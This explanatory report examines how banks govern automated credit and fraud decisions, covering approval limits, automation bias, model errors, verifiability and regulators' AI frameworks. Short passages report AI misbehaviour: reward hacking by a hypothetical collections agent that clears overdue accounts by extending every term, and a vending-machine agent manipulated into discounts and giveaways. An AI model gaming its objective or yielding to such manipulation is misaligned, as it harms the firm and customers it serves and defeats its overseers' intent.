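# Governing automated credit and fraud decisions in financial institutions

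## How banks control decisions, and what changes when software decides

Automated credit and fraud decisions are decisions to grant or refuse a loan, stop a payment or freeze an account that take effect without a person approving the individual case. Software that works this way is an *autonomous decision system*. Banks and card companies have run such systems for many years in card payments and consumer lending. Lately they have begun to add AI agents, which can carry a piece of work from the first document to the final action. Most of a bank's controls over its decisions are older than any of this software. They grew up around people: officers with approval limits, colleagues who countersign, committees that keep minutes. Governing automated decisions is largely a matter of finding out which of those controls still work when no person decides, and what has to take the place of the others.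 (US government documents since October 2026 write "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, or AI. The technology is the same.)

### One loan, decided by people

Suppose a bakery with two shops asks its bank for $300,000 to open a third. The owner submits accounts, tax returns and a draft lease. A loan officer checks the papers, visits the shops, works out whether revenue would still cover the repayments in a bad year, and writes a recommendation that includes an interest rate and the security the bank should ask for.

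Everyone who approves loans has a *delegated authority*, the written limit up to which a named person or a system may commit the institution. The board of directors sets these limits, and examiners using the manual of the Federal Reserve (2020) ask whether it has adopted a written policy that fixes the loan authority of committees and individual officers. Larger loans need more approvers. MUBS's *The Loan/credit Policy*, a set of lecture notes from a Ugandan business school, describes the usual arrangement, with a limit for each approver and separate limits for approvers acting as a group. If the officer's limit is $100,000, a senior credit officer also has to sign for the bakery's loan, and a request for $2 million would go to the credit committee.

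The second signature is a case of *maker-checker*, the rule that whoever proposes a transaction may not approve it. Banks apply it well beyond lending. For example, one clerk enters a large transfer and another releases it. The rule catches mistakes and makes theft harder, because a dishonest officer needs an accomplice.

The bank also keeps a file with the application, the analysis, the approvals and any conditions. If the bank had refused the bakery, US law would have required an *adverse action notice*, a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal, which the bank would have drawn from the file. Examiners at the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, check a bank's policies on lending authorities, document flows and approval processes, and read the minutes of the loan committee. The bank's own auditors may check a year later whether everyone who signed the bakery's file had the authority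 to sign.

Bankers call this division of labour the *three lines of defence*. The first line is the business that takes the risk, here the branch that wants to make the loan. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who challenge the business, and the third is internal audit.

Each step at which the loan stopped until somebody decided was a *human decision point*. The officer's assessment added judgement, including facts that standard forms don't cover, such as that the second shop is busy because of a building site across the road and the builders leave in spring. The file contained a record of reasons, written by the people who had them. The signatures showed who was responsible. The second signature and the committee also caused delay, which limited how many bad loans the bank could approve in a short time. Probably no bank listed delay as a control. It was a by-product of having people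 make the decisions, so a bank can easily lose it without noticing.

Banks also used statistical models long before the current wave of AI. They have separate procedures, called *model risk management*, for building, checking, approving and monitoring quantitative models. The central step is *validation*, in which people who did not build a model check that it is sound and fit for its use.

### Scorecards, machine-learning models and agents

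Suppose the bakery's owner instead applies online for a $5,000 personal loan, with no visit from an officer. In the simplest arrangement, the software uses a scorecard, a fixed table of points added for years in the same job or a clean repayment record and deducted for a credit card at its limit. The software totals the points and might approve applications that score above 200 and refuse those below 160. An application in between is a *referral*, a case that goes to a person for a decision. If that person's decision differs from the system's output, it is an *override*. Anyone who has the table can redo the sum by hand and see why an applicant failed.

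Nobody writes the table for a machine-learning model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes such a model as learning from past cases with known outcomes, adjusting its internal parameters until it reproduces those outcomes reliably. It may combine hundreds of variables in ways that no one can read directly from the model. The line between these models and scorecards is blurred, because statisticians usually derive a scorecard's points from past data too, commonly with logistic regression, which the report counts as machine learning. Both kinds of system can lose accuracy through *drift*, a change over time in the data or in its link to outcomes. Fraud models work in much the same way, but they score payments and must do so while the customer waits at the till. Their most familiar error is the *false positive*, a legitimate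 payment or customer flagged as fraudulent.

An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps, uses tools and acts towards a goal. A credit model returns a number, while an agent could fetch the bakery's accounts, query the credit bureau, notice that a tax return is missing, write to the owner for it, draft the credit memo and, if the bank lets it, issue the offer. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that agents differ from earlier financial software more in the scope of what they automate than in the sophistication of the model. Older systems automated a rule or a prediction, whereas agents automate a workflow, so there is more to check. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) points out that when several agents share a job, changing their order or the information each one receives can change the outcome even though the underlying model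 stays the same.

Giving an agent a limit and a supervisor, as a bank would a junior officer, may not be enough to control it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June 2026 that advised firms to adapt personnel controls so as to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Board dropped the phrase from the final version in October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board now tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A loan officer's abilities seldom change overnight, but PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the same guidance as saying that an agent's capabilities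 can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

### Four levels of authority

The controls a bank needs depend more on what it permits software to do than on the kind of software. US supervisors already classify automated decisions this way. The OCC's June 2026 handbook for examiners of national banks, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, covers automated credit approval under lending authorities. Han (August 2026) distinguishes four levels of permission: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. The table applies them to an agent that works on small-business loans and another that looks for new patterns of card fraud.

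| Level | Small-business loan | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Extracts figures from the accounts and drafts a summary | Groups suspicious payments for an analyst |
| Recommend | Proposes to lend or refuse, and on what terms | Proposes a new rule for detecting the pattern |
| Act with approval | Issues the offer once an officer has approved it | Installs the rule once an analyst has approved it |
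| Act autonomously | Approves, refuses or prices the loan itself | Writes and installs rules itself |

A bank can move an agent from the top row of the table to the bottom by changing its permissions, without changing the software.

The Financial Stability Board describes a system near the top of the credit column, an "AI Approver Assistant" built by a medium-sized regional bank. It extracts data from the documents of small and medium-sized firms and drafts the credit narrative. It cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Its accuracy in extracting financial data was over 80%, and approvers rated more than 70% of the text it generated as valuable reference material. Those figures are respectable for an assistant whose work is read by an approver. If the same software issued the loans, up to a fifth of the extracted data could be wrong and no one would be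 in a position to notice.

The fraud column also has a real example among the Board's cases. A large international bank built an agent in three months that watches for emerging frauds and proposes detection rules. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other causes may have contributed. The agent itself belongs in the middle of the table. But once people approve a rule, software applies it to customers, because the bank processes millions of payments a day and no analyst could approve the rule's effect on each one. Whether such a system is under human control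 or autonomous therefore depends on which decision is meant.

Two common phrases describe a person's role at these levels. A *human in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect, as when an agent acts with approval. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. Once software acts autonomously, the bank also needs controls that do not wait for a person. One is the *run-time check*, which automatically tests a proposed action against set limits before the action takes effect. Another is the *kill switch*, which stops a system at once or cuts it back to a safer mode. Human approval is a weaker control than it looks because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and an officer who accepts every recommendation has in effect left the decision to the software.

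Han focuses on evidence, arguing that a bank must be able to prove more as its software gains authority. In an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine model refresh changed one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the loan threshold. The change would matter little to an officer who considers the score alongside other information. But if the score alone determines the decision, the lender has refused an applicant for reasons it cannot reproduce with its current model.

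### How far adoption has gone

Most of the long-established automation is in card fraud and consumer lending. The Financial Stability Board reports that banks and payment firms of various sizes widely use machine learning to prevent payment fraud, and that several banks have models that approve or decline credit card and car loan applications. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk, and about half of each group had deployed it fully.

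Agents are newer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge researchers, with support from the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, questioned 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. Of these 352 firms, 52% reported active use of agents, but that includes the 29% that were still piloting them. Only 23% had gone further. Among traditional institutions, 45% reported active use, again including pilots. TechCentral (2026) repeated the 52% figure in June in its coverage of the Financial Stability Board's draft.

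Even those numbers probably make the industry look better than it is. Firms volunteered and assessed themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that firms keener on AI may have been more likely to respond. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and only 19 had more than 50,000. The figure also covers agents used for any purpose, including coding and customer service, so the share of firms whose agents lend money or block payments is presumably much smaller.

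The other survey asked banks about credit, treasury and risk decisions. FT Longitude, a research firm owned by the *Financial Times*, ran it with Microsoft and the software company SAS, and IT-Online reported the results in October 2026. Of the 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries, 41% said their banks used agents, close to the Cambridge figure for traditional institutions, but only 10% said AI made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale. Most banks that have agents therefore seem to keep them at the lower levels of authority, or let them act alone only in small parts of the business. 76% of respondents expected autonomous decisions at scale within five years. SAS and Microsoft sell AI systems to banks and gain if others believe that forecast, so it deserves less weight than the answers about the present.

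The 10% figure seems inconsistent with what is known about consumer lending. Nishant Taneja, head of credit risk at the Canadian digital bank Tangerine, told the same researchers that in areas such as retail credit, more than 90% of decisions are AI-based, with very little human involvement, though the bank has deliberately kept people involved in decisions on high-risk portfolios. Perhaps many respondents did not count a scorecard or an older model as AI, or were thinking of larger loans. Either way, the low figure does not show that people still decide nine loans in ten.

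The survey's figures on controls look worse. Of the banks surveyed, 42% lacked defined kill switches for models that cross preset boundaries, and only 19% monitored drift in real time. The sponsors have an interest here too, because gaps in governance create demand for governance software. Real-time monitoring is also a demanding standard and not always useful. Mortgage defaults take months or years to appear, so a bank may lose little by checking its mortgage model monthly, but a card fraud model can go wrong in an afternoon. The missing kill switches are harder to excuse. A bank can tell its staff to ignore software that only gives advice, but it needs a way to stop software that refuses loans or freezes accounts.

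## Why controls built on human approval do not carry over

Having a person approve each loan refusal or account freeze that software proposes would not make the old controls work as they did, because software removes the conditions they relied on. Approval would restore the human decision point and, in principle, the approval limit, the second signature and the file. But these controls worked because each approver saw few cases and had to form a view of them, because one person's errors mostly stayed in that person's files, and because the approver had something to lose.

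### Volume and speed

A lender that receives 20,000 applications a day for cards and small loans would need 4,000 staff hours to review them properly at 12 minutes each, or 500 people working eight hours without a break. With 50 reviewers, each application would get 72 seconds, which is only enough time to confirm that the form is complete and the score is above the cutoff. The software has already checked both. People could not review card payments before approval at any staffing level, because the bank has to respond to the shop's terminal in a fraction of a second.

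Approval limits and second signatures fail first because software makes too many decisions for people to approve. The bank also loses the delay that used to limit the damage from its mistakes. An officer who takes 12 minutes over a case decides 40 a day. If 2% of those cases are $5,000 loans that the bank should have refused, the officer makes about $4,000 in bad loans a day. Software with the same error rate, deciding all 20,000 applications a day, makes $2 million. A file review after twenty working days would find $80,000 in bad loans from the officer or $40 million from the software.

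With AI agents, even deciding what the person should approve is harder. The Financial Stability Board pointed out in its June draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and that it becomes impractical for people to monitor agents in real time as the use of agents grows. An officer who approves only the final offer to the bakery won't see that the agent took the revenue figure from the wrong year's accounts.

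Banks usually respond by having people review only the doubtful cases. This is sensible, and for high-volume lending there may be no alternative, but the software normally determines which cases are doubtful. If it misjudges an application with high confidence, no one reviews the decision.

### Reviewers who stop checking

Suppose the lender did pay for 500 reviewers. If the software is wrong in one case in a hundred, a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day gets a wrong one every two or three days. Each of the hundred or so correct cases in between gives the reviewer a little more reason to think checking is a waste of time.

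The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about control rooms in industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators also lose skills they no longer use, so the person who must take over in an emergency is out of practice. And when a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

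Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a judgement with a known answer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Bainbridge would have predicted this fall, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of it.

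Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested automation bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors with sound advice. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial was small, but it counts against the idea that a training module will fix the problem.

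In a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment did not involve real borrowers, and a bank could brief its reviewers better. But many banks now rely on much the same arrangement, in which an experienced person sees a recommendation and can reject it.

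Maker-checker suffers most when the checker starts from the maker's answer and nearly always agrees with it. The rule assumes that the checker would notice something the maker missed, but such a checker does not provide a second opinion. The Financial Stability Board advised firms to investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. US examiners were also warned that merely clicking "approve" is not real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). However, a high agreement rate does not by itself show that oversight is failing, since reviewers should nearly always agree with a very good system.

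The legal scholar Ben Green thinks weak oversight can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. The policies then make faulty systems easier to defend, because an agency can point to the person who was supposed to catch the errors. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The review covered public bodies, but a bank gives its board the same reassurance when it says that a person approves every refusal.

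### One model, one mistake

If one of a bank's 100 loan officers misreads the policy on self-employed applicants, the mistake affects about 1% of those applicants, while an equivalent fault in the bank's only credit model affects all of them.

Suppose each officer is somewhat too strict or too lenient, by an amount that varies between officers with a standard deviation of σ. If their errors are independent, the average error across n officers has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so with 100 officers it is a tenth of that of a single officer. For a single model with the same spread of possible errors, the standard deviation stays at σ because there are no independent errors to average.

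Officers' errors are not independent, because officers attend the same courses, follow the same manual and read the same newspapers. Before 2008, many of them were wrong about house prices at the same time. If ρ is the correlation between any two officers' errors, the standard deviation of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at 0.3 and 100 officers, this is 0.55σ, so the bank's overall error is a little over half that of one officer, rather than the tenth it would be if the errors were independent. Having many decision-makers does protect a bank, but less than the story of the one bad officer suggests.

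The bank also loses a way of detecting error, because it can no longer compare one officer's decisions with another's. An officer who refuses twice as many self-employed applicants as anyone else stands out in the monthly figures. When one model decides every case, the bank has to create a comparison itself, for example by running a different model alongside it.

However, a single model is easier to correct than 100 officers. The bank can fix the model once, whereas retraining the officers takes months and some will forget what they learned. It can also run the model on 50,000 old applications in an afternoon to look for the fault, though someone has to think of doing so.

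The same reasoning applies between banks. The Financial Stability Board warned that reliance on common models and data could make firms behave alike and so worsen a downturn. An applicant whom one bank wrongly refused used to have a fair chance at another. If the second bank has bought the same model, it will probably refuse the applicant too.

### Reasons nobody wrote down

When loan officers decide on a bakery's application, an auditor who opens the file a year later can follow their reasoning and phone them if it is unclear. An automated decision may leave a record of only the inputs, a score and the outcome.

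Han calls the resulting shortfall the "Verifiability Gap" and defines it for each decision:

G = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The more authority a system has, the more the bank must be able to explain. If an agent may refuse a loan, an examiner can ask six months later exactly why it did. How much the bank can explain depends on whether it can reconstruct the process and explain the decision faithfully from the inputs and rules that actually produced it. The gap between what the bank must explain and what it can explain does not depend on accuracy, so a bank may be unable to account for a refusal even when it was correct.

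Han finds that neither recording the model version nor logging every result, as banks tend to do, is sufficient for agents. When a vendor hosts the model, fixing its version number does not preserve the other things that shaped the answer, such as the vendor's instructions to the model or the data that outside tools returned that day. A log of results leaves out how the agent reached them. In one of Han's studies, a system working on real credit applications reproduced its decisions perfectly on repeat runs even though it could no longer tell the applications apart, so an auditor who tested only for consistency would have passed it.

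An agent can also produce a fluent written rationale, but the text may not describe the process that led to the decision, so it is not a reliable substitute for the officer's memo. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents capital-markets firms in Europe, Asia and the United States, told the Financial Stability Board in July 2026 that it was unclear whether reasoning traces and action logs should count as explanations. In the same letter, it asked regulators to work out an answer with firms (GFMA, 2026).

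### Dismissal, bonuses and reputation

Delegated authority relies partly on trust in the officer's character and partly on the officer's fear of the consequences of bad decisions. An officer with a $100,000 limit knows that after a run of bad loans they will lose a bonus and perhaps their job, and that other banks will hear about it.

Pay affects how loan officers screen applications. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) had loan officers in India assess real past applications under different pay schemes. Officers whose pay depended on how the loans turned out put more effort into screening and made more profitable decisions. But a bonus for the number of loans made gives officers a reason to approve weak ones, and banks have had to design controls against their own bonus schemes.

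The threat of losing a bonus can deter a person but not software, which optimizes whatever objective its builders gave it. The nearest thing it has to a bad incentive is a badly specified objective. The Financial Stability Board mentions reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that raises its score without achieving what its designers wanted. For example, if a bank measures an automated collections agent by how many overdue accounts it clears, the agent might clear them by offering every borrower a longer term. A human collector could do the same, but would know it was a trick and would have to worry about being found out.

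The bank cannot simply transfer the pressure that human approvers faced to the people who review the system's decisions. Reviewers have to explain a mistaken override, but they can blame the system for a mistake they agreed with. Unless the bank changes how it judges reviewers, agreeing is safer for their careers, which reinforces automation bias. The executives responsible for the system do have something to lose, but they are far removed from individual loan decisions.

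### Changes after approval

A bank approves an officer's lending limit once and reviews it perhaps every year. It can do so because the officer stays recognisably the same between reviews. Committees approve new models in much the same way, based on tests done before launch.

An agent may change without anyone at the bank deciding to change it, for example because the vendor updated the underlying model. The Institute of International Finance, a trade association of banks and other financial firms, says in its submission to the Board that vendors increasingly add AI features or model updates to existing products without telling clients beforehand. According to the Institute's *Response to Consultation*, more than half of the firms in its 2026 survey could not validate outside models as thoroughly as their own. The bank may also be unable to return to the previous version.

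Other changes come from inside the bank. Suppose a committee approves an agent to draft credit memos. A few weeks later a manager rewords its instructions to make it "more decisive", and the IT department connects it to the system that sends out offers so that officers don't have to copy the text across. Each change looks routine, but together they let the agent make loans when the committee approved it only to draft memos.

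In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, recommended that banks put a gate between each phase of AI adoption. A bank would use AI first as an input to people's decisions, then as a co-pilot and finally as an agent, and would make sure of its controls and accountability before moving to the next phase (*Hsu*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Hsu took the sequence from the history of electronic trading. It is good advice for a planned programme, but the memo-writing agent never went through a gate because nobody thought of the changes as a new phase.

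Here the banks' representatives largely agree with their critics. GFMA wrote that approval before launch is not enough for systems whose capabilities may change afterwards, and asked for more attention to monitoring them in operation. Han would require new authorisation whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. This is stricter than an annual review and could be expensive for a bank with hundreds of agents and several vendors.

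### Agents as "synthetic employees"

Banks know how to control staff whose work they cannot fully observe, so the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) short-lived advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" was appealing. The draft advice was non-binding, but Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) noted that the FSB "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider the safeguards it proposed.

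In July, GFMA and the bank JPMorgan Chase submitted strikingly similar objections. Both accepted that some controls on agents may resemble controls on employees, but said that firms should concentrate on accountability and oversight instead of the label. In its *Response to Consultation*, JPMorgan Chase wanted to keep much of the substance: an identity for each agent, access only to what its task requires, delegated authority and a named human owner.

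When the Board removed the phrase in October, it also asked for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that require an agent to seek a person's approval, CNA reported. The Board said it strengthened its recommendations on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among firms and the distinct risks of the technology. The two July letters may therefore have had some influence, though they had not asked for more human oversight.

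Comparing an agent to an employee is useful for access rights but misleading for almost everything else. A manager who promotes a clerk infers, usually fairly, that someone careful with small loans will be careful with larger ones. That inference is less reliable for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. The agent worked out which speciality drinks employees wanted and found suppliers, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who asked and offered to deliver products in person. Months later, a version with better models and a second agent as its "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then gave away a PlayStation and lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

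Models have improved much since then, so those losses are not a fair measure of current agents. But success in one office did not predict success in another, where customers tried harder to exploit the system, and that lesson still applies to banks. A lending agent that does well in a pilot with ordinary applicants may still fail once fraudsters start applying.

Scale also weakens the comparison between agents and employees. A fraudster who learns how to fool an employee has fooled one person, but a bank may run a thousand copies of an agent, and the same deception can work on all of them at once. If the bank stops using the agent, it will probably replace it with the next version from the same vendor, which may have the same weakness.

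### The case for the existing rules

Much of the industry's case against human approval starts with evidence that people were not very good at these decisions. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) reports that an insurance company gave identical cases to its underwriters and compared the premiums they set. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that loan officers in India were less likely to approve an application if they had just approved the previous one, for reasons unrelated to its merits.

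People also discriminate. Hanson, Hawley, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in mortgage lending*, emailed US loan originators under names that suggested the sender's race. A name associated with African Americans reduced the chance of a reply by as much as having a credit score 71 points lower. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them, so human oversight was a source of the discrimination it was supposed to prevent.

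Adding a person to a good system can also make it less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people, and to improve it when the people were better. If a bank's model predicts default better than its officers do, requiring officers to review its decisions could lead them to turn away good borrowers.

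The Institute of International Finance warns that if rules imply all oversight must be human, firms will move people from riskier cases to low-value checking. AI may prove better than people at watching for rare events over long periods, the task at which Bainbridge found people weakest. In the Institute's 2026 survey, 81% of firms already used AI to automate or support the governance of their AI models. GFMA asks supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists, and Green would probably agree.

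A bank is legally responsible for its decisions, whether a person or a system makes them. In January 2024, officials from four US agencies said that they already had the authority they needed. "It doesn't matter what label you put on it," said Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators say banks responsible for ensuring AI complies with law* (2024). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues similarly in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that federal guidance has stopped short of making rules for banks' use of AI, but examiners already have tools for making sure that the systems operate safely. US state supervisors also chose to work within existing law when they gave their examiners an AI framework in September. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases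 Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* explains that the framework adds no substantive requirements. A separate set of AI rules would soon be out of date and might duplicate rules on credit, fraud and outside suppliers that banks already follow.

This argument is strong, and it is mostly right about volume and automation bias. A run-time check can examine all 20,000 applications without lapses in attention. Given the experimental results, 72-second reviews are not worth defending merely because a human performs them. JPMorgan Chase, which favours targeted changes to existing frameworks, still wants people to approve irreversible or high-impact actions, but accepts that such review has practical limits when agents act in many steps or work together.

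A faulty model can wrongly refuse many applicants at once, whereas the inconsistency of human lenders gave some of those applicants a second chance. Automated oversight could make this worse. If the lending agent and the agent that checks it both run on the same vendor's model, they may misread the same document in the same way, and the bank loses the independent second review that maker-checker is meant to provide. The Institute of International Finance mentions comparing outcomes with alternate models, which would help to the extent that those models differ.

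The industry has only a partial answer to the problem of missing reasons and incentives. Officers' memos were imperfect evidence, since a person can write down a respectable reason for a refusal that had another cause, but the officer could at least be questioned. Existing law can require a bank to have reasons for a decision, but this does not ensure that evidence for them exists. Naming a human owner for the system, as JPMorgan Chase proposes, restores some of the personal stake. This works better if the owner can suspend the system when something looks wrong without serious personal consequences, even if the bank loses a day's sales.

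The claim that existing frameworks suffice looks weakest when systems change, partly because of the regulators' own record. In 2024 Barr expected language models to meet the standards of model risk management. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agencies had clarified that their model-risk guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. GFMA concedes that some model-risk practices may not transfer directly, because vendors withhold the training data and test methods that a validator would normally examine. Even the OCC, which told its examiners in November not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, acknowledged that controls developed for older technology may be inadequate, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act, which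 tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "framework" to mean both a bank's legal duties, which probably need little rewriting, and its procedures for meeting them, which need considerably more. Most of the industry letters say that the procedures need rewriting when they discuss specifics. A bank also cannot count on returning to the old procedures in an emergency. The Board's draft suggested that firms might continue an AI-enabled service manually if a vendor failed. The Institute of International Finance replied that this could be unrealistic for high-volume automation, because firms do not keep the necessary staff in reserve.

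## Deciding what a system may decide, and who answers for it

A bank that rewrites its procedures for automated decisions should start by listing the decisions. A list of systems is easier to compile but less useful, because an entry such as "card fraud software" can cover decisions to decline a payment, text the customer for confirmation, freeze the card, release a held payment, and rank alerts in the analysts' queue. On a busy Friday, that ranking determines which customers wait until Monday for their money.

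For each decision, the bank first records what staff contributed when they made it themselves, then ranks the decision by the harm a mistake could do, decides how much authority the software has, names an owner and sets a review date. The bank ranks the decision before building the system, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose whichever rank lets the system launch.

### From a list to a written authority

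The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, will expect banks to keep an inventory that lists each AI system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). For minor uses like proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, MAS considers a few basic rules sufficient, such as a ban on entering client information.

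Banks are probably most likely to skip recording what the human step did before it was automated, and the procedures manual won't help much with this. Suppose an analyst used to phone customers before releasing a held payment. According to the manual, the call confirmed the customer's identity. The analysts know that it also let them hear whether someone was coaching the customer in the background. And customers who waited an hour for the call sometimes realized that the "police officer" who had told them to move their savings was a thief. An automated agent that releases the payment when the customer taps a button in the app may confirm identity better than the call did, but the bank loses the chance to hear coaching and the delay that gave customers time to think.

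For each of these functions, the bank can find another control, keep a person doing it, or do without it. Doing without is often reasonable, but someone should make that decision deliberately and sign it.

Ranking can begin with a rough estimate of how much harm the software could do before anyone stops it:

harm before detection = cases per day × share that go wrong × harm per case × days until someone notices

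Suppose an agent releases 1,500 held payments a day, averaging $2,400 each, and fraudsters find a story that makes it release 5% of them wrongly. That costs the bank or its customers $180,000 a day, or $720,000 if victims' reports take four days to reveal a pattern. A second agent drafts memos for 30 business loans a month, averaging $300,000 each. If one memo in 20 contains a serious error and officers catch half of those, the bank lends about $225,000 a month on wrong figures, though most of the borrowers will probably repay anyway. These estimates leave out harm that is hard to measure in dollars, such as a refused mortgage, and they are only as reliable as the guess about how soon someone would notice the problem.

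The bank then writes down the system's delegated authority, choosing among the four levels from assisting to acting autonomously. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's note for banks, recommends setting boundaries that the bank can test. For example, the bank could replace "Handle routine holds", which is too vague to test, with "Release holds of up to $500 on payments to anyone the customer has paid at least twice in the past year, and no more than 400 an hour", which a run-time check can enforce.

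An officer's written authority rarely needs an hourly limit, since nobody can sign 400 loans in an hour. Software needs a limit on its hourly total as well as on each case. In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026), Menon asks why anyone would give an agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager". Most agents should have tighter boundaries than such a manager.

A system's authority to make decisions should lapse on its review date unless someone renews it. Otherwise it continues whenever a busy committee fails to review it. Granting the system new permissions should bring the review forward, even if the model stays the same.

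### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a detailed scheme for ranking by consequence in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It wrote the framework for its own examiners. The framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to a law firm's commentary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Examiners may still refer to it when they inspect national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out. The framework can therefore help banks anticipate examiners' questions, but it does not specify how much control is enough. Its central principle is that control intensity "could increase" with the consequences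 of failure or misuse, and much of the rest is worded as cautiously. The OCC also expects to revise the document regularly.

The framework has sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. For an agent that releases fraud holds, *purpose* covers what the agent may and may not do, who can start it and which systems it can access. *Risk* covers the consequences if it releases the wrong payment. *Control* includes the safeguards against that, from human approval to defences against people who try to manipulate the agent's instructions. *Oversight* covers who monitors the agent and who answers for it.

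*Resilience* is the bank's ability to contain a failure and recover while payments keep moving. The OCC means more than outages here, since an agent can release the wrong payments while running without a technical fault. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the bank may then need to identify every affected customer, assess the harm to each and have someone independent confirm that it has put things right. *Assurance* is the evidence, from testing, records and audit, that the controls still work.

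Examiners rank a use by its consequences, how much agency the bank has given the software, and how much human oversight there is. Technical sophistication counts for little. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Banks can easily overlook such an agent, because model reviewers focus on complicated models that are hard to understand, while a short script that moves money may belong to the operations department and go unnoticed.

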